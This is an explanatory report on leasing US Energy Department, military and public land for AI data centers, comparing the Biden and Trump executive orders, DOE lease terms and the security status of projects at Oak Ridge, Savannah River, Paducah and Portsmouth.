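# Siting AI data centers on federal and military land in the United States

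## Why AI computing might be placed on government land

Since January 2025, the United States government has offered land at nuclear sites and military bases to companies that want to build AI data centers. The company leases a parcel from the government, pays for the buildings and runs them as its own business. Supporters tend to cite electricity and permits. Some also cite security, arguing that foreign spies have good reason to target the machines and that the government already owns and patrols the land around places such as nuclear laboratories and air bases.

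### What is in the building

A data center is a building or campus full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network lines that keep them running. In its January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, the White House defined an AI data center as one "used primarily with respect to developing or operating AI". A frontier AI data center can train or run models at or near the state of the art.

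The computers hold graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the large amounts of arithmetic AI requires. A single Nvidia B200 GPU draws 1,000 watts at its peak. That is almost as much as an average American household draws, according to *Special Compute Zones*, a 2025 policy paper by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on 25,000 GPUs that drew about 30 megawatts. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly planned a single machine that would draw up to 5 gigawatts (GW), about 167 times as much and enough to require the output of several nuclear power plants.

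Electricity is still a small part of the cost of AI computing. IFP estimated that building a data center with Nvidia's previous generation of chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and that electricity cost about a twentieth of that yearly amount. Owners therefore run the chips day and night. At those prices, a site with 100,000 chips wastes about $3 million of computing each day it is idle.

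Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies this file has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organization RAND, focuses on this file because it is so expensive to produce. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Once the weights leak, the owner cannot make them secret again. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which this happened to one of the most capable models of its time.

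The size of the file helps its owner a little, since the owner has a better chance of noticing terabytes being copied out. But a commercial operator can't simply disconnect the model from the internet, because customers expect to reach it at any hour.

Some of the information worth stealing is not stored in files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's work to the methods that make AI systems cheaper or better. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A researcher can reveal such a method in a short conversation at a conference far from the data center.

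An adversary who can't copy an AI model may try to stop it or tamper with it instead, a danger that RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) considers alongside theft. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) identifies loss of power, physical attack and cyberattack as the most acute threats to AI data centers. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns that very large projects, such as a proposed 40,000-acre campus in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and 9 GW power station, concentrate great economic and military value in a few fixed places. Some former officials, industry insiders and lawyers want security at data centers to be closer to that at nuclear plants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*.

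### Who would attack it

RAND sorts attacks into classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The classes are points along a scale, and real attackers fall between them.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker after an easy target | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
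| 3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spy or insider | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

An insider is a person with authorized access who steals, sabotages or helps others do so. Insiders fit the table badly because they may have no budget or hacking skill. RAND puts them beside the crime syndicates because a robust defense against either takes a comparable investment.

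Besides having more money than criminals, foreign states have legal cover at home, can intercept communications, and can combine hackers with human agents and physical operations. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 class 4 operations a year. States can also recruit or plant insiders, using methods that, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, include bribery, extortion, seduction and getting the state's own candidate hired.

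Counterintelligence means detecting and stopping spying by foreign states, which includes vetting employees, visitors and owners. A company can do part of this alone, but IFP argues that private firms generally lack the expertise to hold off the most sophisticated attackers and need help from US intelligence agencies. It adds that competition discourages firms from trying, since a developer that spends enough on security to keep out the best Chinese hacking groups may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

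### The argument for federal ground

The owner of a data center in an ordinary industrial park controls only its own plot. Anyone with the money can buy or lease the lot across the road, including a front company for a foreign intelligence service. From there, an observer can photograph staff, log deliveries, or prepare a break-in. With the right equipment, they can also try to pick up the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off.

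A reasonable argument for putting AI data centers in the middle of large federal reservations is that they are easier to protect there. The government owns the land on every side, so the nearest outsider may be miles away. Armed guards already patrol and can turn people back. Counterintelligence officers already work there because foreign intelligence services were interested in these sites long before anyone built a data center. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged the Department of Energy (DOE) in *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) to put security first when choosing sites, arguing that data centers will become prime targets for theft and sabotage.

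The security argument assumes that the leased parcel is inside the guarded area and that the guards and officers protect the tenant's interests as well as the government's. Government ownership of the land doesn't guarantee either. CNAS called the land an opportunity and advised the department to develop controls stricter than commercial standards, which would be unnecessary if the lease already provided them.

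A guarded perimeter helps mainly against physical intrusion and some kinds of surveillance, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 44 methods of attack in nine groups. Attackers can exploit stolen passwords, unpatched software and poisoned components as easily at a remote site as at a suburban one. The experts in that study consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat to secret methods. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft of requirements for stopping class 5 attackers, treats physical security as the foundation of every other protection. The two judgments are compatible, because an intruder who can touch the machines can undo many software protections, while keeping that intruder out does not prevent attacks over the network.

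### Three kinds of federal land

The Energy Department holds the nuclear and laboratory sites, many of them left over from the weapons programs of the Second World War and the Cold War. The sites are large and often have heavy power lines, and the department has long protected secrets there. Some are no longer in use, such as the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, which has been under environmental cleanup for years. The department announced a data center campus at Paducah in July 2026.

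A military base normally has a fence, gates where guards check identification, and a commander with the power to keep people out. The Air Force has offered land it considers underused at five bases.

Open public land, by contrast, has no guarded boundary as a whole, and giving it one would defeat its purpose. The Bureau of Land Management, an Interior Department agency, manages about 245 million acres, mostly in 12 western states. It holds them for the public's "use and enjoyment", according to its *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*, and people hike, hunt, camp and graze cattle there.

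A proposal near Boise, Idaho, shows why the difference matters. *4 million square foot data center proposed on public land near Boise* (Dawson, 2026) reported that a company named Rhea Data had applied to build the data center, which would have about 92 acres of floor space, and a natural gas power plant on bureau land just southeast of the city. The project is at an early planning stage, and local officials and environmental groups oppose it, according to *Data center project highlights concerns on public land use* (McCandless). The site would be on federal land in the full legal sense, but Rhea Data would still have to put up its own fence and hire its own guards, as it would on private land it had bought. Federal ownership would offer one advantage, since a hostile buyer couldn't easily purchase the land next door, but people could still park on open public land nearby and watch the site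 with a camera.

A data center on federal land may still rely on local emergency services. In June 2026, the bureau approved its first data center, on 88.5 acres near Boulder City, Nevada. A city representative complained that the city's own police and fire department would have to respond to emergencies on the federal parcel (Boise State Public Radio, *Residents liken fight over data centers between small desert city and feds*, 2026).

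The tenant's right to use such land is also insecure. The bureau approved the Nevada project by amending a permit for a solar farm. In September an administrative judge froze the approval, finding that the bureau had probably acted arbitrarily in treating the data center and the solar farm as much the same. The bureau then asked to take the decision back and reconsider it. Groetzinger (2026), in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, gives this account and argues that the statute on rights-of-way, which lists pipelines, roads and power lines among its permitted uses, doesn't extend to data centers. No court has decided the point, and Groetzinger writes for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes the policy. The bureau has nevertheless received at least 16 more proposals. In early December 2026 the Nevada project still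 faced legal and environmental scrutiny, according to FOX 13 News Utah's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

### Reasons other than security

Much of the interest in government land, even in laboratories and bases, has more to do with speed and access to power than with security, which open public land hardly offers. The stated aim of the July 2025 order on data centers was a "rapid and efficient buildout", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). CNAS, which did make the security case, began with energy, which it called a critical bottleneck that slow permitting had made worse. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, according to IFP, so a big empty site near existing power plants or high-capacity transmission lines is valuable to a developer who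 wants to build quickly.

Building on federal land also gives local opponents less control over a project. In July 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommended that the government lease Defense and Energy Department land for data centers, citing "avoiding the need for state and local zoning" as the reason. IFP likewise listed federal land among the places where a developer could build quickly because "local control is limited". Local resistance has grown since then. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes county moratoriums already in force and bipartisan bills for statewide ones. Boulder City had voted against the Nevada project on city land before the developer turned to the bureau. Officials want to speed up AI development and get past this opposition, according to SEJ's news summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing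 Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Its example is a $100 billion project at Paducah with 2 GW of new gas power.

The agencies that control the land also have reasons to host data centers. The Air Force will accept rent in cash or in kind, and if a developer builds a dedicated power source, the base gets first refusal on its electricity during a grid outage. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says the service chose its five bases for their infrastructure, local markets and strategic importance, and expects mainly commercial customers.

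According to the same document, the Air Force will "move the fence" where it can, setting up a new perimeter so that people can reach the data center without entering the guarded part of the base. Construction crews would then not have to pass through base security every day. The tenant's workers will have to meet the base's security requirements only where the location makes a new perimeter impossible. This is convenient for the tenant and probably for the base, but it puts the data center outside the fence, and much of the security argument for federal land depended on being inside it. It is unclear how much of the protection on federal land a private tenant gets, and how much money and time the tenant must spend to get it.

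## What the presidential orders required and what remains of them

A private data center on federal land is better protected than one on private land only if the site or the lease provides the extra protection. President Biden addressed both in Executive Order 14141, which he signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. President Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14318. Only some of Biden's security terms have since reappeared in what the Energy Department asks of tenants.

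### From site to lease in under six months

The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) gives the full text of Biden's order. Section 4, on federal sites, set this timetable for the Defense and Energy Departments:

1. By February 28, the head of each department would identify at least three sites, "if possible", that a company could lease for a frontier AI data center and the clean power plants to supply it.
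2. Each department would then check that it had the legal power to lease each site.
3. By March 31, the two departments would invite companies to compete for the sites that passed. The competition would close within 30 days.
4. By June 30, they would announce the winners.
5. By the same date, each department would have a procedure for winners to apply for leases.

Applicants had to submit plans for financing, construction, AI training and the eventual removal of the buildings. They also had to propose "lab-security measures", including rules on which people and materials could enter. The departments would judge the bids on sixteen criteria. One was the strength of those measures and the applicant's ability to carry them out, and most of the others concerned money, energy, labor, the environment and experience.

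The winner would own its data center but not the land under it. Biden told the departments not to require the owner and the operator to be the same company, so one firm could own the building, a second could run it, and a third could store its model weights there. The order's lease terms applied to companies that had a contract with one of the departments. An AI developer that rented computers in the building would probably have been bound only through its rental contract.

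### Ten criteria for choosing land

Biden asked the departments to favor sites with ten characteristics, as far as was feasible:

1. enough suitable terrain, with workable slopes and soil
2. little harm to local communities, natural and cultural resources, endangered species or harbors
3. nearby communities that wanted to host AI infrastructure
4. ready access to high-voltage transmission lines
5. an area likely to meet federal air-quality standards, with a cancer risk from air pollution no higher than the national average
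6. no nearby waters that would trigger federal water permits
7. few restrictions on building or on rights-of-way
8. ready access to high-capacity telecommunications
9. suitability for access roads and other temporary construction works
10. no feature that would make a data center there compromise "a competing national security concern".

These criteria described land where a company could build quickly. Only the tenth mentioned national security, and it protected the government's other work from the data center. No criterion concerned who owned the neighboring land, how close the public could come, whether guards patrolled, or whether counterintelligence officers worked nearby, so a field beside a public highway could have met all ten.

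Biden's staff may have thought this too obvious to write down, since both departments already guard much of their land. A Secretary could still prefer a well-guarded site, but the criteria slightly favored less guarded ones, because easy rights-of-way, room for new roads and few restrictions on land use are more likely at the edge of a reservation than in its guarded center.

### The security terms of the lease

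Most of the order's security provisions were in the lease terms in section 4(h). Tenants would have to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including protection of AI model weights. The Commerce Department would pick the standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, after consulting the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The AI Safety Institute would also write new security guidelines for training and running frontier AI.

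Owners and operators would have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluation of the models developed, run or stored at the site. The agreement was meant to help find out whether the models posed national-security risks. The evaluations might show how much damage a stolen model could do, but they wouldn't make theft more difficult.

Tenants would also have to report who was investing in the data center and in the AI models running there. Either department could require tenants to limit or end the involvement of anyone it distrusted on national security grounds. A foreign state that buys a stake in a tenant may gain access that physical security can't prevent.

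Finally, tenants would have to work with the government to regularly assess their models' implications for national security. They would also have to give it access to those models for national-security uses, on terms at least as favorable to the government as market rates.

Biden ordered the Defense Department to write separate regulations for the hardware within a year, with penalties for violations. The Energy Department would impose much the same rules on its own sites. The rules would include the requirements for the high-impact level of FedRAMP, the program through which federal agencies approve cloud services.

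These security demands were more specific than those a landlord normally makes, though the departments had to include the lease terms only as far as their legal authority and the public interest allowed. Almost all of the duties, including protecting the site, fell on the tenant. The government would set standards and screen investors, but section 4 did not require it to patrol the leased parcel, control the surrounding land or assign counterintelligence officers to the site.

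Biden's order required private tenants to pay all costs, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines, eventual demolition and fair market rent. They would aim to start construction by January 1, 2026, and to have the data centers running at full capacity by December 31, 2027.

### The Energy Department's list of 16 sites

The Energy Department did not open a competition by March 31. On April 7 it published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), a set of questions to industry that did not commit the government to anything. The request kept the general timetable of Biden's order, with construction starting by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, but it cited an order on AI leadership that Trump had signed in January as the basis for its policy.

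The department's power to lease land comes from Congress, not from either president's order. Section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows it to grant leases and easements (rights to use land for a limited purpose, such as a power line). At Paducah it can also use the Hall Amendment, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. This provision of the defense authorization act for 1994 lets the department lease property it no longer needs at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring. When Trump revoked Biden's order, the department kept its power to lease and could still negotiate security terms, but it no longer had a presidential instruction to do so.

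The April request listed "secure locations" among the advantages of the department's land, alongside electric power and the chance to work with its laboratories. But it also asked developers what challenges they foresaw in building there, and gave physical security and cybersecurity as examples. Security can be both an advantage and a challenge, because the guarded gates that protect a site also cause the delays that the Air Force hopes to avoid by moving its fences. It's hard to know how many developers saw security mainly as an obstacle, because the department said it would not publish a compendium of the answers.

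An appendix described land at each of the 16 sites:

| Site | Land described | Guards, fences or related remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | About 62,000 department-owned acres in an 890-square-mile site | None |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 3,556-acre former uranium enrichment site | None |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 3,475-acre former uranium enrichment site | None |
| Argonne, Illinois | 110 acres | None |
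| Brookhaven, New York | At least 90 acres near the main entrance | None |
| Fermilab, Illinois | About 110 acres on the northern edge | None |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | About 45 acres at Morgantown, West Virginia; parcels of about 45 and 11 acres at Pittsburgh | Inside secure perimeters |
| National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Colorado | 11 acres just west of the main campus | None |
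| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 562 acres, about 100 of them suited to early development | "No national security concerns" |
| Pacific Northwest, Washington | 295 acres owned by the city of Richland | None |
| Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, New Jersey | No parcel specified; the laboratory occupies about 88 acres of a university campus | None |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | About 40 acres | None |
| Sandia, New Mexico | Two parcels of about 9 acres | On an Air Force base, for "added security" |
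| Savannah River, South Carolina | No parcel specified; 310-square-mile site | None |
| Pantex, Texas | About 380 acres preferred | None |
| Kansas City, Missouri | 50 acres | Security fence, access gate and roving patrols |

At some of these sites, the government did not own the land it described. The city of Richland owned the Pacific Northwest parcel, which it had received from the department in 2015 for economic development. At Pantex, where the government assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons, a second area of about 5,700 acres belonged to Texas Tech University.

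In the April request, only the entries for the National Energy Technology Laboratory, Sandia and Kansas City listed guards, fences or a military base as a feature of the land. On July 24 the department chose four other sites, Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Size, rather than indifference to security, could explain the choice. The parcels with a described perimeter were all 50 acres or less, whereas the department later gave priority to 44,000 acres at Idaho alone, according to Perkins Coie. Still, the April request described substations and cooling water at the four chosen sites in far more detail than security.

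### What Trump's order removed

The July order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), revoked Biden's order in one sentence. Most of the rest concerns faster environmental reviews and permits, and one short section covers federal land.

| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers covered | Frontier AI data centers | AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power |
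| Energy Department land | At least three sites by a fixed date | Sites the Secretary identifies, with no minimum or date |
| Military land | At least three sites by a fixed date | Suitable sites, when the Secretary finds it "necessary or desirable" |
| Interior Department land | Power plants to supply the data centers | Sites the Secretary identifies, with no limit to power plants |
| Choice of tenant | Open competition judged on sixteen points | Competition on military land; elsewhere, consultation with industry and the Commerce Department |
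| Security standards, including model weights | Required in the lease | No provision |
| Model evaluation by the AI Safety Institute | Required in the lease | No provision |
| Reporting and exclusion of investors | Required in the lease | No provision |
| Government access to models | Required in the lease | No provision |
| Hardware security regulations | Due within a year | No provision |
| Costs | Tenant pays everything, including market rent | No rule for tenants; federal loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects |
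| Electricity | New clean power to match use hour by hour | No clean-power rule; support extends to gas, coal and nuclear equipment |
| Start of construction and operation | Targets of January 1, 2026, and December 31, 2027 | No dates |

Trump's order never mentions model weights. A project that "protects national security" can qualify for federal support, but the order does not define the phrase, and a large enough project qualifies without meeting that test. The only security condition on the use of land applies to military bases, where leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping troops and bases safe, so this condition, like Biden's tenth site criterion, protects the host from the tenant.

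The change to Interior Department land also matters for the security argument. Biden had wanted the department's open public land for solar, geothermal and other power plants, and had limited data centers to Defense and Energy sites. Trump's order dropped that division, so a data center on unguarded open range now falls under the same federal policy as one at a nuclear laboratory.

It is harder to judge how much protection was lost when Trump revoked Biden's order. The Energy Department had not yet invited bids, and the hardware regulations weren't due until January 2026. The revocation canceled instructions to write security terms, but no Energy Department tenant under the program lost a safeguard it already had. After the revocation, each office could decide for itself how much security to require.

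### What returned at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy invited bids for its four sites between September and November 2025. Its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which covers two areas at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is the fullest public example of the terms. Different offices ran the other three competitions, whose security clauses may differ.

The screening of owners has returned and is in some ways stricter than under Biden's order. Bidders must be US entities with majority domestic ownership and control. They must certify that no participant is an "entity of concern", a category that includes companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Secretary of Energy, in coordination with the head of the department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, can add others that pose an unmanageable threat to national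 security or risk of intellectual property theft.

This screening for foreign influence continues throughout the lease. Bidders disclose their foreign connections and must report relevant changes, such as a new foreign owner, within 15 business days. The department can require a person or company to leave the project, and can end the lease if it can't reduce a serious risk enough. Bidders can't appeal its decisions. Those who might fall under the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, must also explain how they will deal with the committee.

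The Oak Ridge rules may not cover an AI developer that rents the computers. They focus on the bidder and the members of its project team, and it isn't clear that such a developer would count as a team member. Biden's order covered investment in the AI models as well as in the building. Oak Ridge bidders must describe who will use the data center, and subleases need the department's written approval, so officials could at least ask about the developer.

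The Oak Ridge request restores security requirements in a looser form. Each bidder must submit a security plan covering cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. After choosing a winner, the department expects to refine the plan with it "based on existing standards", but the request does not specify which ones. Biden's order would have had NIST select the standards for every site. Under the Oak Ridge process, two tenants could negotiate quite different levels of protection, and the public might not learn what either had agreed to.

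The scoring gives bidders little reason to offer more than the minimum security. The most important factors are the return to the government, which is mainly rent, and the bidder's finances. The project description and project plan are the least important, and the security plan is one of the project plan's seventeen parts. The department can reject a bidder whose security risks it can't reduce enough, so a poor security plan could still lead to rejection. But a company that planned to stop a top-tier foreign intelligence service would gain few points for it, and the expense might leave less money for rent.

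The main text of the request does not mention model weights or AI model evaluation. All that remains of government access to models is an invitation for bidders to discuss providing computing to the department or its researchers. Depending on the project, the department can add clauses from an appendix of possible mandatory terms, so a tenant could still face further requirements.

The leases would still be "solely funded by the applicants", according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, though bidders may apply separately for federal loans. Expected durations of six to 18 months for development and one to two years for construction have replaced the fixed dates.

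### Land without services

Under the Oak Ridge request, the lease by default covers the use of land and does not include "any utilities or other services from the Government", so a tenant that wanted federal guards would have to negotiate for them. The department described the offer as a real estate transaction, to which the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases, does not apply. The tenant therefore can't assume that the lease comes with the security arrangements of an ordinary federal contractor.

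At Oak Ridge, the land adds little protection. The 95-acre area reserved for a data center is outside the laboratory's fence, a state highway runs through it, and it has no security protocols or access restrictions of its own. The other area, at a former uranium enrichment plant, has none either. Non-federal land surrounds it, and a museum and visitor center next to it are open to the public every day. Some land west of the 95-acre area, including patrol roads, is closed to the public, but the request does not extend those patrols to the tenant.

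The tenant must build whatever fence the department considers necessary, at its own expense. Federal officials can enter at reasonable times for purposes compatible with the tenant's use of the land, and at any time in an emergency. The tenant may not build or do anything that harms the security of the federal site. Most of these clauses protect the government from the tenant. They may help the tenant indirectly, since a department that doesn't want foreign influence next to its laboratory will want to keep it out of the data center too. But they don't oblige the government to keep anyone off the leased parcel.

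Idaho looks similar in this respect. The department told developers that it would supply land but no access to its internal power network, its water rights or a fiber connection, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. The department has previously encouraged tenants there to sign separate service contracts with the company that runs the laboratory. Hogan Lovells did not specify the services, but if they include guards or access control, a tenant might be able to buy some of the site's protection separately from the rent.

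A signed lease could add protections that a solicitation leaves out. The Oak Ridge files include a draft lease for the 95-acre area, with the tenant's name and the rent still blank. According to a summary in Sweetspot's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land*, an entry in a procurement database, the government would keep rights of entry and security and could end the lease in a national emergency or if the laboratory's mission changes. The right to impose security measures does not oblige the government to provide them. The right to end the lease could worry a tenant with billions of dollars of chips on the site.

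At Savannah River, the Department of Energy chose the contractor Amentum for negotiations. The selection was not a final lease award, and any agreement would still depend on safety and security evaluations, according to the department's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project*.

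## The Energy Department sites and the state of each project

On July 24, 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its 16 listed sites for data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said building there would strengthen national security, make the grid more reliable and reduce energy costs. The department did not explain in its announcement how the buildings would be guarded.

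The largest project is at a fifth site, the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant near Piketon, Ohio. Portsmouth was on the list of 16, but the department did not choose it in July 2025. OpenAI has since agreed to rent 17 data center buildings there from SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank. Most will probably be on private land outside the federal site.

| Site | Land | Developer and intended user | Planned power | Latest known stage | Security measures in the announcement |
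|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 44,000 priority acres | Unclear | Unclear | Department invited bids in fall 2025; outcome unclear | None |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Parcels of 95 and 150 acres | None | None set | Department was turning down the proposals in August 2026, for now | Request for proposals required a security plan and screening of owners |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Unspecified part of a 310-square-mile site | Amentum, with DC BLOX; user unknown | 1 GW data center, 2 GW of generation | Lease negotiations from July 2026 | Lease depends on safety and security evaluations |
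| Paducah, Kentucky | Unspecified part of a site of about 3,550 acres | Brookfield, with NextEra for power; user unknown | 1.8 GW data center, 2 GW of gas generation | Partnership from July 2026; no signed lease in late August; completion due in 2031 | None |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 189 leased federal acres; most buildings on private land | SB Energy, for OpenAI | 8 GW of computers in a 10 GW complex | Early grading in November 2026; first 800 megawatts due in 2028, completion in 2032 | None |

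### Idaho and Oak Ridge

The outcome of the competition in Idaho is unclear. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press story from late July, covered the Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River projects but did not mention a developer for Idaho. The story was mainly about Kentucky, so this omission is weak evidence that the department had not chosen a developer.

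At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department offered 95 acres just west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park. The second parcel included 83 acres of a national historical park on the site of K-25, a complex that had enriched uranium for atomic bombs. Companies from several industries attended an online briefing on October 15, 2025. The department requested proposals on October 27 and received some before the December 1 deadline.

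By late August 2026, the Energy Department was turning down data centers at Oak Ridge, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Ben Williams, a spokesman for the department's cleanup office at Oak Ridge, said it would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He did not rule out allowing data centers at Oak Ridge later.

Williams gave no reason beyond the department's wish to focus its resources elsewhere. He said that Oak Ridge, Portsmouth and Paducah all had attributes that suited them to AI, such as land, water, transmission, infrastructure and transportation routes. His examples did not include security, though he may not have meant the list to be complete. The two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these don't apply in the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning rules.

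The security terms in the department's request currently bind no one because Oak Ridge has no tenant. The leases at Paducah and Portsmouth could include similar terms, but the department did not mention any when it announced those projects.

### Savannah River

In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River. Amentum would build a 1 GW data center and 2 GW of generation, using natural gas at first and advanced nuclear reactors later. DC BLOX, a digital infrastructure company, is one of its partners, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

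Savannah River may fit the security argument better than Portsmouth or Paducah. The government built it in the 1950s to make plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons, and the department still manages nuclear waste and other nuclear materials there, which it will have to protect whether or not a data center is built. Amentum has also worked for the government for decades, so it presumably knows how to operate under federal security rules.

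The site is about the size of New York City, and World Nuclear News did not say where on it the data center would go. Its report also did not name an AI company that would use the computers.

NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams said the partnership could strengthen national security, and Amentum's chief executive, John Heller, made a similar point about AI and energy. In the remarks quoted in the report, neither described how the site would protect the data center. More concretely, the department requires any lease to pass safety and security evaluations, but the evaluators may only check whether the tenant endangers the nuclear work, not whether the tenant is protected from spies.

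### Paducah

The department announced its Paducah partnership on July 29, 2026. Brookfield, an investment firm that manages more than $1 trillion, would develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus. NextEra Energy, a power company, would build and own the energy infrastructure, including 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. Private investment would exceed $100 billion, and construction would finish in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

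Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the agreement to supply electricity. The department did not say how many acres the campus would cover. It said only that NextEra would build "at or near" the campus, so some of the power equipment may end up outside the federal site. According to Pounds, the department was still working toward a signed lease in late August.

The department has not named a user. It called the project a campus for AI and high-performance computing, so the work there could range from training a frontier model to running engineering simulations. A frontier model would probably need far more protection than the simulations would.

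Paducah stopped enriching uranium in 2013. The department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News. Workers still have to demolish buildings, take apart uranium converters and treat a large plume of contaminated groundwater. If both schedules hold, the data center will share the site with cleanup crews for more than 30 years. The department will therefore have a reason to keep control of parts of the site, but many outside contractors will also have a legitimate reason to work near the data center.

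The Paducah announcement mentions energy security and the race to lead in AI, but not guards, fences, counterintelligence or model weights. The department cited the site's transmission lines, water, fiber and available land as advantages.

### How Portsmouth became the largest project

The Trump administration announced the Portsmouth project in mid-February 2026 as part of a trade deal with Japan, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026). On March 20, officials held a groundbreaking ceremony at the former enrichment plant. In a fact sheet that day, the Department of Energy (2026) said it was leasing federal land to an SB Energy affiliate for the data center campus.

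SoftBank and SB Energy planned 10 GW of data centers and 10 GW of new power generation, at least 9.2 GW of it from natural gas. The trade deal included $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for the gas plants. SB Energy would pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and substations, which it would develop with the utility AEP Ohio. It would also pay to speed up cleanup of the federal site. In April, the Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) again described the data center as being on leased federal land.

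OpenAI announced on August 17 that it had agreed to lease about 8 GW for 20 years, while SB Energy would build, own and operate the campus. The agreement consists of 17 leases, one for each building, between SB Energy subsidiaries and an OpenAI affiliate, according to *SB Energy*, an entry in Baxtel's industry directory. The leases are "triple-net", which normally means the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent.

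Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and will supply the computing systems. It also guarantees part of OpenAI's payments on the first nine buildings. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the loss. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes that figure to the Wall Street Journal.

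The number of parties makes it hard to tell who is responsible for security. On the federal parcel, the Energy Department is the landlord of an SB Energy affiliate, and SB Energy is OpenAI's landlord. OpenAI has the models to protect, but SB Energy will operate the buildings. Any security terms in the department's lease would probably apply to OpenAI only if SB Energy passed them on, and the lease would not cover the private land.

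### Why reports give both 8 GW and 10 GW

The 8 GW figure is the "IT load", the power that the computers can use, and the 10 GW figure is for the whole complex. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised the developer, describes a 10 GW data center in which OpenAI will take 8 GW of IT load.

SB Energy gave a more exact number in its registration statement, which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before listing on the stock market. The 17 buildings would have about 8,024 megawatts of IT capacity, according to *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026). Nine of them account for 4,248 megawatts and the other eight for 3,776, an average of 472 per building. Nvidia's initial credit support covers 4.25 gigawatts, which matches the first nine buildings, and Nvidia has an option to back the rest.

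OpenAI has therefore leased all the computing capacity in the 17 buildings, and the one-fifth difference between the two figures is not capacity left for other customers.

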